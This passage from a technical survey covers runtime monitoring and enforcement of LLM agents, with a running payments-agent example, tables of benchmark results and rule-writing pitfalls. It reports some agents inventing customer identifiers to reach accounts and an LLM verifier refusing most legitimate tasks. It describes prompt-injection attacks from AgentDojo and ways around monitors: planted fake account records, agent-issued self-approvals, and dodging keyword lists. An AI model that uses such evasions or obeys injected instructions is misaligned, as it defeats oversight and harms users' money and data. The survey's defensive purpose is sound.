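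Someone who sees an inconclusive verdict from the monitor can't tell whether to keep waiting. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) notes that such a verdict doesn't rule out a conclusive one later. It is better to check before deployment whether the monitor can still reach a conclusive verdict. Bauer proved that deciding this is PSPACE-complete for LTL rules, the same complexity as LTL model checking, so there is probably no quick test based on what the formula looks like.

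All safety rules are monitorable, and so are some other rules, such as ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p. If r holds at the first step, the verdict is "true", and if none of p, q and r holds at that step, it is "false". An execution in which p alone holds at every step satisfies the rule, and one in which q alone holds at every step breaks it, but the monitor returns "inconclusive" forever in both cases. So an execution that never gets the verdict "false" may still have broken a monitorable rule, unless the rule is a safety rule such as S.

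Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for 97 LTL formulas from Dwyer and colleagues' collection. In 43 cases (44%), the monitor had a single inconclusive state, so it could never reach a verdict. Many rules that engineers write therefore need rewording before anyone can monitor them. For example, adding a deadline to L turns it into a safety rule, and the monitor then needs only a counter.

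If the agent's task has an end, the monitor can also wait until then and judge the complete execution. *AgentLTL* (2026) takes its rule language for LLM agents from work on LTL over finite executions. Engineers write the rules directly in terms of tool calls and their arguments, and use the same rules to check recorded and live executions.

### What monitoring costs

In the worst case, a rule of length n needs a monitor with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. As in synthesis, one exponential comes from translating the formula and the other from making the automaton deterministic. The monitors for the 54 monitorable formulas in Dwyer and colleagues' collection were much smaller. Each had about as many states as the formula was long, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. An engineer can avoid the second exponential by leaving the automaton nondeterministic and having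 the monitor track all the states it could be in, which takes more work per event.

Monitors for concurrent systems can be much larger. When several components act independently, an engineer may want a verdict that doesn't depend on the order in which their events reach the monitor. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) constructs such monitors, but no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds their size.

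Once the monitor for S exists, it does one table lookup per event and stores only its current state. Thirty payments agents with a monitor each would need thirty stored states, whereas a model checker has to handle 4³⁰ combinations. Monitoring avoids this state explosion because it tracks only the execution that occurs.

Memory becomes a problem when rules refer to data. If the payments agent handled many requests at once, a monitor would have to match each payment to an approval of the same request. The usual solution is *parametric monitoring*, which keeps a separate copy of the automaton for each value, here each request number. It can delete a copy once the agent has answered the request. A rule that allows payments only to accounts that appeared in earlier records needs more memory, because the monitor has to store every account that has appeared, unless the rule has a time limit.

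*Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) measured how much three monitoring tools slowed down Java programs. In the most demanding program, the fastest tool, RV, added up to 260% to the running time, JavaMOP always added more than 440%, and Tracematches added more than 1,350% or crashed. In another program, RV added 62% on average, JavaMOP 139% and Tracematches 203%. RV could save memory by deleting finished copies of the monitor more actively, but this would make it slower. In a Java experiment in *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019), most of the overhead came from the instrumentation rather than the automaton.

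LLM agents are usually easier to monitor because they produce far fewer events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that MonPoly, a monitor for rules that involve data and time limits, processed between 52,000 and about 800,000 events per second with at most 14 megabytes of memory. An LLM agent, by comparison, often takes seconds to decide on a single tool call.

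### What the guarantee covers

A monitor's verdict applies only to one execution, up to the latest event. If the events are correct, a verdict of "false" means that a violation happened. A model checker can't guarantee this if its model includes executions that the agent can't produce. If the payments agent handles 1,000 requests a day, its monitor will report about one unapproved payment of real money a day.

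A period without violations is still evidence about the future, and the rule of three applies to it as it does to a series of passed tests. The requests are real, so there is no need to check whether they are realistic, although their mix may change later.

In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that checking a BDI agent before deployment is not enough if the agent learns, because it may adopt goals and plans that didn't exist when it was verified. Costantini proposes that the agent check its own behaviour against conditions chosen by the designer, when needed or at a set frequency. Checking at intervals takes less computation, but a violation between two checks may go unnoticed.

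Dantas and colleagues found that, for LLM agents, runtime monitoring was the most mature approach in their survey and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees covered only the next step or a short period ahead. *SoK* (2026), an overview of formal methods for fact-checking, treats monitoring as a complement to verifying the whole system, which is currently impractical when the system contains a language model. It adds that basic temporal logic can't express some useful rules, such as a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling period. A monitor for that rule needs a specification language that supports arithmetic.

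### What a monitor cannot observe

Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a monitor has enough information. If two executions look identical after instrumentation and mapping, but only one breaks the rule, no monitor can judge both correctly. If no such pair exists, a correct monitor is possible in principle.

For example, suppose the payments agent has two open requests and the log records approvals without request numbers. The approver approves one request, and the agent pays request 2. The log shows "approve, pay request 2" whichever request the approver approved, so the monitor can't determine whether the agent broke S. It could report a violation whenever it can't rule one out, but this would produce false alarms.

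Dropping events can also change the meaning of a rule about time. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events and the mapping discards routine events before the monitor counts them, an old approval will look recent.

Some actions never produce an event. If an engineer wraps the payment tool but the agent can also reach the bank's website through a browser, a payment made there won't appear in the log. Ferrando points out that the internal steps of an outside agent are hidden too, even when the monitor receives updates about its task. A language model's statement that somebody approved an action isn't evidence that they did.

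*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts that let a monitor indicate when missing information prevents it from judging whether a property holds. One means that the visible events will never show whether the property holds. Another means that the answer is unknown but the monitor will never observe a violation.

### Predicting violations

An ordinary monitor reports a violation of S only after the payment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) aims to warn earlier by estimating how likely the agent is to break a rule later.

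To use ProbGuard, an expert first chooses true-or-false statements about the situation, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of true and false values becomes a state of a Markov chain. ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded executions. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", so the estimate is about 17%. ProbGuard also gives a small probability to plausible transitions that never occurred in the recordings. While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

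In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned of collisions and traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Stricter thresholds extended this to as much as 38.66 seconds. The calculation took about 100 milliseconds for driving and less than 50 for household robots.

The payments agent is harder to predict than a car heading too fast towards a junction, because its defect is random. The probability of an unapproved payment is 1 in 1,000 while the agent waits and rises to 1 in 10 after a timeout. If the alarm threshold is a 5% risk, the monitor warns before every unapproved payment, but in nine out of ten cases the agent would have correctly rejected the request. If the threshold is 20%, the monitor never warns. The prediction also depends on the expert's choice of descriptions. If none of them recorded whether a request had timed out, the chain could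 not distinguish the dangerous state from the harmless ones.

### A replay of recorded attacks

How well monitoring works for LLM agents depends heavily on what their logs contain. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by running MonPoly on existing recordings. Most came from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent may read instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or another document. The AgentDojo recordings, all with GPT-4o, included 6,680 executions with attacks, 1,931 of which succeeded, and 123 without attacks. They also used 483 attacks from STAC, in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one, and 571 records from R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent behaviour.

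Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices. A list of keywords assigned each tool to a type. Two narrower rules checked where the payee of a transfer or the recipient of an email had come from.

| Recordings | Rule | Attacks or unsafe cases flagged | Ordinary cases flagged |
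|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | all five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | all five general rules | 71.8% | none recorded |
| R-Judge | all five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | approval before moving money | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | payee must appear in account records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDojo, office work | approval before sending data out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
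| AgentDojo, office work | recipient must appear in contact data | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The general rules cause too many false alarms to be used for blocking actions automatically. If one execution in 1,000 contained a successful attack, they would flag over 400 executions for every attack they caught. The false-alarm rate of 29.3% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%, because there were few ordinary executions. About half of the successful AgentDojo attacks triggered an alarm before the final harmful call, and another 18% triggered one only at that call.

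The false alarms came mainly from gaps in the recordings. None of the AgentDojo executions contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment, which a list of forbidden words could have done equally well. Only 6 of the STAC attacks and 2 of the R-Judge records contained an approval. None of the three collections recorded the time of each event or the state of the system before and after it, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. In one of these logs, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the monitor can check such rules, but not how useful they are in practice.

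Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data and an approval number. Better logging alone wouldn't fix AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In 52.5% of the executions recorded from τ-bench, where customers talk to the agent throughout, the customer gave permission before the agent made a change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure attack detection.

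The more specific rules caused fewer false alarms because they used information that the recordings did contain. An attacker's account number typically appeared only in the text of a planted message, while a genuine supplier's also appeared in the list of past transactions. But when the researchers used these rules together with the other general ones, the share of ordinary cases flagged across executions from many models fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%.

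The payee rule was also too lax about where account numbers came from. A planted line formatted like an account record made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the cases it had previously flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to accept an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack completely without reducing detection or adding false alarms, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

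The choice of monitor made no difference on the STAC recordings, where four monitors flagged the same 347 attacks: MonPoly, the independently developed DejaVu, the researchers' own program and VeriMon, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. But monitors that agree can all be wrong if they read the same faulty events, and the mapping from events to rules was much less reliable. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tools with "Slack" in their names, so the monitor counted 595 ordinary calls as approvals, each of which suppressed later alarms. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

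### Rules about place, time and text

Some violations depend on several kinds of information at once. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition. Each step is allowed by itself, but the aircraft must not cross the line with that marking and that cargo.

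The framework uses a separate monitor for each kind of information:

- **Place:** This monitor searches a map of both physical locations and computer systems. It can check whether an aircraft comes too close to a threat, or whether a patient's record could reach an unauthorised computer through the channels that are currently open.
- **Time:** This monitor checks the order of events and deadlines, using past-time rules like those for MonPoly.
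- **Text:** This monitor searches documents for words from a fixed list.

The place monitor is separate because no single first-order temporal rule can express "reachable through any number of connections" for networks of every size. An engineer could list all the routes through a small network, but the list would be out of date as soon as the agent opened a new channel.

The framework has four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The overall verdict is the worst that any monitor returns. "Presumably" means the verdict rests on a rough check, such as the word search, whereas Bauer and colleagues' "inconclusive" reflects uncertainty about the future. All the rules here concern the past or the present, so later events can't change a verdict.

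The researchers tested the framework on nine attacks and nine legitimate executions. Each monitor alone stopped two of the attacks, and the best pair stopped six. All three together raised no false alarms and stopped eight attacks, or all nine if a presumed violation counted as a violation. A simpler guard that judged each call separately stopped three attacks and refused a third of the legitimate executions. The monitors took about 5 microseconds per event on average.

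Nine attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate, since the 95% confidence interval extends to 30%. The framework again made no mistakes in 400 randomly varied scenarios, which lowers the upper bound to about 2%, but that bound applies only to variations on attacks that the researchers had designed against their own rules. An attacker could also evade the text monitor by avoiding the words on its list. Only the time rules had been checked with an established monitor.

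The researchers then looked for ways around the monitors and found two serious gaps. Three tools could create or copy a patient's record without triggering the place check. The agent could also grant itself the approval it needed to release a record, and the time monitor accepted it. They fixed the first gap by adding the missing checks and an automatic test that tries every tool able to store a record. For the second, they recorded who issued each approval and ignored any from the agent. The monitor for S needs the same protection, because it would accept an unapproved payment if the payments agent could write "approve" in its own log.

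## Blocking or replacing actions that would break a rule

The monitor for S gives its verdict after the payments agent has paid. An enforcer works out what that verdict would be for each action the agent proposes, and can intervene before the action happens. Like a monitor, it tracks one execution and needs no model of the agent. It must also determine which actions still leave a way to keep the rule, as a synthesis tool does.

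Suppose the approver has timed out and the agent tries to pay. The enforcer could respond in several ways:

| Response | Execution | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | request, timeout, pay | broken | kept |
| Stop the agent | request, timeout | kept | broken |
| Block the payment and let the agent choose again | request, timeout, then usually reject | kept | kept if the agent eventually chooses to reject |
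| Replace the payment with a rejection | request, timeout, reject | kept | kept |

Stopping the agent protects the money but leaves the customer without an answer. Letting the agent choose again works here because the defect is random. It picks the payment twice in a row after only 1 timeout in 100. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation would pick the payment every time. Replacing the payment with a rejection works for both kinds of agent, and L then holds as long as every wait ends.

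### What an enforcer can achieve by stopping the agent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop an execution can enforce only safety rules. Such a monitor has to decide without knowing what the agent will do next. Under L, once a request arrives, the agent may never answer it if the monitor lets the agent continue, but the request will go unanswered if the monitor stops the agent. A safety rule avoids this problem because its violation happens at a definite step, and an execution that ends just before that step satisfies the rule.

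A monitor also can't enforce security policies that require comparing executions, because it observes only one. For example, whether an agent's messages leak a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different.

The theorem doesn't imply that a monitor can enforce every safety rule. "Answer within 20 steps" is a safety rule, but stopping the agent at step 20 doesn't produce an answer. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. In the payments model, an enforcer can prevent payments and rejections but only observe requests, approvals and timeouts.

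Schneider also points out that enforcing a stricter rule enforces the original one. In the extreme case, the monitor forbids everything. To exclude such useless monitors, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two requirements. An enforcer must be *sound*, meaning that every execution visible to the outside world obeys the rule. It must also be *transparent*, meaning that an execution which already obeys the rule comes through unchanged, or at least with the same meaning.

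### What inserting and holding back actions adds

Schneider regarded replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as much the same as stopping the agent. Ligatti and colleagues showed that an enforcer able to insert its own actions and hold back the agent's can enforce more rules, including some liveness rules and some that mix safety and liveness.

For example, suppose a transfer consists of a debit from one account and a credit to another, and the rule is that a matching credit must eventually follow every debit. This is a liveness rule, so a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it. An enforcer that can edit the execution holds back each debit until the agent attempts the matching credit, then releases both. If the agent never attempts the credit, the enforcer never sends the debit to the bank. Correct transfers still go through in the original order, but with a delay.

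The general result covers what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. In the example, an agent that makes one transfer at a time repeatedly reaches a point where no debit is outstanding, and each time the enforcer can release everything it has held back.

The method fails if the agent needs the result of the debit before it can attempt the credit. It also can't hold back outside events, so it doesn't help with L, where the customer has already made the request.

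An enforcer can still insert a rejection if the payments agent has not answered within 20 steps. This is sound for both the 20-step rule and L, but it is not transparent for L, because the agent might have answered at step 21 and so satisfied L. Most companies would accept that because they would prefer a deadline to a guarantee of an eventual answer.

### Shields

An enforcer that checks only the next action can intervene too late. Suppose the payments agent can schedule a transfer while it waits for the approver, and nobody can cancel a scheduled transfer. Scheduling doesn't break S because it isn't a payment. But if the approver then times out, the bank will still pay, and the enforcer can't stop it.

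A *shield* prevents this by looking ahead. Before the agent starts work, a synthesis tool computes the winning states, from which the agent can be sure of keeping the rule. For each winning state, the tool lists the actions that lead only to winning states.

While the agent works, the shield tracks the current state and checks each proposed action against the list. It allows actions on the list and replaces any other action with a listed one.

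In the example, scheduling a transfer without approval leads to a state that is not winning, because the environment can then win by timing out. The shield therefore forbids scheduling while the agent is waiting but allows it after an approval. Every winning state where the agent has to act has at least one listed action, so the shield can always replace a forbidden action with a listed one.

A shield can also act before the agent chooses, by showing it only the listed actions. The program that withholds the payment tool from a language model works this way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) describes both versions for agents that learn by trial and error.

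Building a shield takes as much computation as other synthesis and relies on the same modelling assumptions, but during an execution the shield only has to look up a state in a table. It is also much smaller than a complete agent, because the agent still chooses among the listed actions. For example, the shield only has to check whether somebody approved an invoice, while the language model can decide whether the invoice looks suspicious.

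For a safety rule, the list can contain every action that keeps the rule enforceable, so the shield never interferes more than necessary. That doesn't work for a liveness rule such as L, because no single delay breaks the rule, but delaying forever does. The shield needs a deadline or some other measure of progress to determine when to force an answer.

### Switching to a simpler controller

For aircraft and robots, engineers often replace the whole controller instead of a single action, an approach called *runtime assurance*. Lui Sha described the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the system. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the simple controller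 when necessary. US F-16 fighters have a system that works on this principle. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

The verification of the simple controller covers only certain starting states. No controller can save an aircraft that is already too low and descending too fast, so the switch has to come early enough. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Let Reach(x, T) be all the states the system could enter within time T of state x, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

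Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here T is the time until the next check, plus any delay in making the switch.

For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. The simple controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The decision module checks twice a second, and the complex controller might accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared between checks. By the next check, the robot could have travelled 1.125 metres and reached 2.5 metres per second, and would then need another 3.125 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch if the wall is less than 4.25 metres away. A module that waited until the wall was 2 metres away could switch too late.

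The argument requires no knowledge of the complex controller beyond the limits on what it can physically do, so the safety margin has to assume the worst case within those limits. If the decision module checks rarely or has only a rough estimate of the robot's speed, it will often take control from a complex controller that would have braked in time.

For the payments agent, the simple controller could be a few lines of code that reject every open request. A rejection takes effect at once, so the switch can wait until the agent tries to pay. But software actions can also go ahead after the switch, as the scheduled transfer would, and in that case the switch has to happen before the agent schedules the transfer.

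### Rules that check the next action

Enforcers for LLM agents usually sit between the language model and its tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing the rules they enforce. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. In one example, the event is an agent being about to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member of the user, and the response is to ask the user to confirm the transfer. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break and have it choose again.

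The researchers tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it wrote 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these. A person inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. In two of the 25 risk categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code didn't contain the fault the instructions asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs.

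AgentSpec prevented a simulated household robot from completing any dangerous task in ten categories. Without it, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec, so the rules interfered with some safe behavior. AgentSpec also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios tested. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the coding agent took 25 seconds per task on average.

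A rule can easily be sound but far from transparent. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write a rule against dangerous pouring, its rule banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

### Rules about the order of actions

AgentSpec's conditions mostly concern the current state and the next action, but rules such as S depend on what happened earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which enforces rules about whole sequences of tool calls. In one example, a customer service agent may look up an order only after identifying a customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C can query the company's database to check who owns the order.

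Agent-C checks each tool call while the language model is still producing it. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can resume from just before the call. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C must prompt those models again from the start. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error instead of executing a forbidden call.

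Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They report that, for GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of executions that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 66.1% to 70.6%. In their separate results for each domain, task completion rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in airline. Weighted by the number of tasks, these results average about 61% without Agent-C and 64% with it, which is lower than the overall figures but still an improvement.

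The 100% figure follows from the design, because Agent-C never executes a call that would make the rules impossible to satisfy. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. Like Schneider's monitor, Agent-C can't force the agent to take that action, so the language model can end the session without it. Agent-C then marks the execution as having ended in an error.

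More surprisingly, the agents completed more tasks under enforcement, and small models gained the most. Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% of the retail tasks within the rules on its own and 42.1% with Agent-C. Many of its unrestricted executions didn't count because they broke a rule, and Agent-C turned some of these into acceptable ones by making the model try something else. The larger Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% alone, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. Enforcement also slowed it down, to an average of 480 seconds per task instead of 333.

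*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses automata instead of a solver. Each rule is a *contract*, written in LTL over finite executions, that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must keep if the assumption holds. If a tool call would break the guarantee, ContrAgent blocks it and returns a message that can include the required next step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund. ContrAgent also tracks unfinished obligations, prompts the agent to complete them at the end of a session, and reports a violation if the agent doesn't.

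The researchers compared ContrAgent with two alternatives on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks in each of seven areas, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures added to the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
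| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second language model refused almost as many legitimate requests as harmful ones, which made the agent safe but nearly useless. Adding the procedures to the prompt worked for simple tasks but not for complicated ones. As the number of conditions in a procedure rose to ten or more, the share of permitted tasks that the prompted agent completed fell from 87% to 18%. With ContrAgent, the share never fell below 77%.

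With ContrAgent, completion of permitted tasks in healthcare fell from 90% to 83%. The agent received the message about the blocked call and could have tried again, but it didn't. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is based on, so an independent test would be useful.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o from AgentDojo. ContrAgent would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, but one ordinary task would have failed. However, its lists of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's correct solutions, which a company wouldn't have for real requests.

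### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It also used τ-bench, with two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared an ordinary agent with one in which the same language model served as a planner, an actor that proposed tool calls, and a verifier that approved or rejected them. In the strictest version, the verifier's prompt also contained the company's safety rules.

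The best-known result is that the verifier blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke a rule, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The first figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The full results compare the ordinary agent with the strictest version:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
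|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier, so blocking can't be why safe completion was so rare. The verifier also barely changed the overall completion rate. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although the planner accounted for part of the increase.

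Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but their figures give only limited support to that explanation. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error. On the retail tasks, the claim that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection in the strictest version is based on three cases.

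A mismatch between the verifier and the final audit explains more. The audit counted an execution as unsafe if the agent used an identifier that it had made up, which GPT-OSS-20B did in 93.7% of its retail executions. In one of them, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system gave it access to an account. But the verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity, including those in which the agent could invent one. Because the verifier had to approve these searches, the 94.1% can't have included most of the invented identities that the audit counted as violations.

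Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, judged executions by the same rules that Agent-C enforced. Their published rule for looking up an order requires an earlier successful search for the customer, but it accepts any email address in that search, so an agent that guessed a real customer's address would satisfy it. Some executions they counted as fully compliant might therefore have failed Sah and colleagues' audit.

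How strictly an audit counts violations can greatly change its results. When Xiao and colleagues examined recorded executions from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of the tasks four times in a row, depending on the area. It completed none of them four times in a row without breaking a rule. The main reason was a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97% to 99% of its successful executions. Breaking this ban matters much less than making an unapproved payment, but both count equally in a measure that includes any violation.

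The type of verifier probably matters too. Sah and colleagues used a language model with 9 or 20 billion parameters to recognise violations, while Agent-C and ContrAgent use exact checks. On SOPBench, the second language model did badly as a judge even with a stronger agent. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models and still gained a great deal from Agent-C.

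Sah and colleagues' verifier also didn't enforce its rules completely, because the system carried out the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. A verifier with this exception would reduce the payments agent's unapproved payments from 1 in 1,000 requests to 1 in 100,000, but it would not guarantee S. The exception had little effect on the results, because only 28 executions reached the limit. In each, the verifier gave the same reason all three times, so the agent was stuck, as a blocked payments agent would be if it always made the same choice.

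The studies also differ in their agents, simulated customers and audits, so their figures can't show how much each factor contributed. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as very low because it comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

Sah and colleagues propose closing the main gap with ordinary code that rejects any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session. This is a safety rule, so an enforcer can uphold it just by blocking actions. To finish the task, the agent then has to ask the customer for the missing details. In one case, the verifier rejected a booking change by one of their airline agents because the agent hadn't checked who the customer was. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, confirmed the customer's identity and made the change.

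## Where the rules and the model come from, and what follows when they are wrong

All four methods need a rule, and model checking and synthesis also need a model. Engineers usually write both from documents in ordinary language, and language models now often produce the first draft. Testing and runtime verification still work if the model is wrong, but a mistake in the rule affects all four methods. A model checker, for example, may correctly prove a property that isn't the one the engineers intended.

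### Mistakes in the rule

Even rule S has a gap. It forbids payment between a request and its approval, but it doesn't limit how often the agent can pay after the approval, so the execution *request, approve, pay, pay* satisfies S. This gap doesn't show up in the payments model because every payment leads back to Idle, where the only possible action is a request.

Suppose a programmer now makes the agent repeat a payment whenever the bank's reply fails to arrive. Sometimes the bank has already made the payment and only the reply got lost, so the payee receives the money twice. Tests that use S as their check would pass this agent, a monitor for S would report nothing, and an enforcer for S would let the second payment through. An accountant who compared the bank statement with the list of approvals would find the problem. To close the gap, the company can add a second rule:

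(¬pay W approve) ∧ □(pay → ○(¬pay W approve))

The agent then can't pay before the first approval, and after each payment it can't pay again until a new approval arrives.

A translator can also get a rule backwards. "The agent pays only if the approver agrees" can turn into "the agent pays if the approver agrees", or □(approve → ◇pay). The faulty agent satisfies this rule because it pays every approved request. A model checker would prove the rule, tests would pass, and a monitor would stay inconclusive forever. Synthesis is a little more likely to expose the mistake, because the rule allows the tool to return an agent that pays after timeouts, and an engineer might notice this when trying the agent out.

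Trying a new rule on a few executions whose verdict the author already knows takes little effort. An execution in which the agent pays after a timeout should break the rule but satisfies the backwards version, so it exposes the mistake. This only catches mistakes the author thinks of, though, and few people would think to try paying twice.

Some rules hold regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a programmer renames the event "request" to "payment_request" in the agent and the model, but not in S. No execution then contains a "request", so S is *vacuously* true. The model checker passes the faulty model, every test passes, and a synthesis tool allows every move.

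A verifier can detect this by asking the checker to prove □¬request, which means that no request ever arrives. The proof should fail immediately, and if it succeeds, S is vacuous. With a monitor, the verifier can count how often it leaves its start state. If the company handles 1,000 requests a day and the monitor has never reached Open, something is wrong with the rule or the events. Such mistakes used to be common in hardware design. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that about 20% of rules typically passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new design.

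A rule's formula can also be correct while one of its words refers to the wrong event. Suppose the approver can now refuse a request, but the mapping from the log to the rule turns every reply into "approve". An agent that makes the same mistake pays after refusals, but the monitor reads *request, approve, pay* and reports nothing. A model checker whose model uses the same labels proves S, and a synthesis tool builds an agent that pays after any reply. The keyword that matched "Slack" in Kekatos and colleagues' replay caused this kind of error.

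Logic alone can't detect this mistake, because the formula doesn't depend on what its words refer to. A test can detect it if the tester scripts a refusal and judges the result by the script, not by the agent's log. A monitor can detect it only by also reading a separate source, such as the approver's records.

### Mistakes in the model

Suppose the company has added the second rule but kept the old model, in which every payment succeeds in a single step. The model checker proves both rules for the repaired model, but the agent still repeats payments when a reply gets lost. The verifier has to add a row to the model in which a payment with a lost reply leads from Approved back to Approved. The checker then finds the sequence *request, approve, pay, pay*.

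A monitor for the second rule would detect the first double payment without any change to the model. Testing would detect it only if the simulated bank sometimes lost a reply, and a tester who shared the modeller's assumptions about the bank would not simulate that. A synthesised agent would have no instructions for a missing reply, and the guarantee wouldn't cover any that a programmer added.

False assumptions have the same effect as missing transitions. If we assume that every request is approved in the next step, □(request → ○approve), the checker ignores every execution with a timeout, and the original faulty model satisfies S. The assumption might look harmless to someone who knows that the approver answers 99 requests in 100. Monitoring, or testing with an approver that never responds, would still expose the defect.

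*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says the main criteria for judging formal verification as evidence of safety include how well the model matches the system, whether the proofs are sound, and how good the tools are.

### How well language models translate rules

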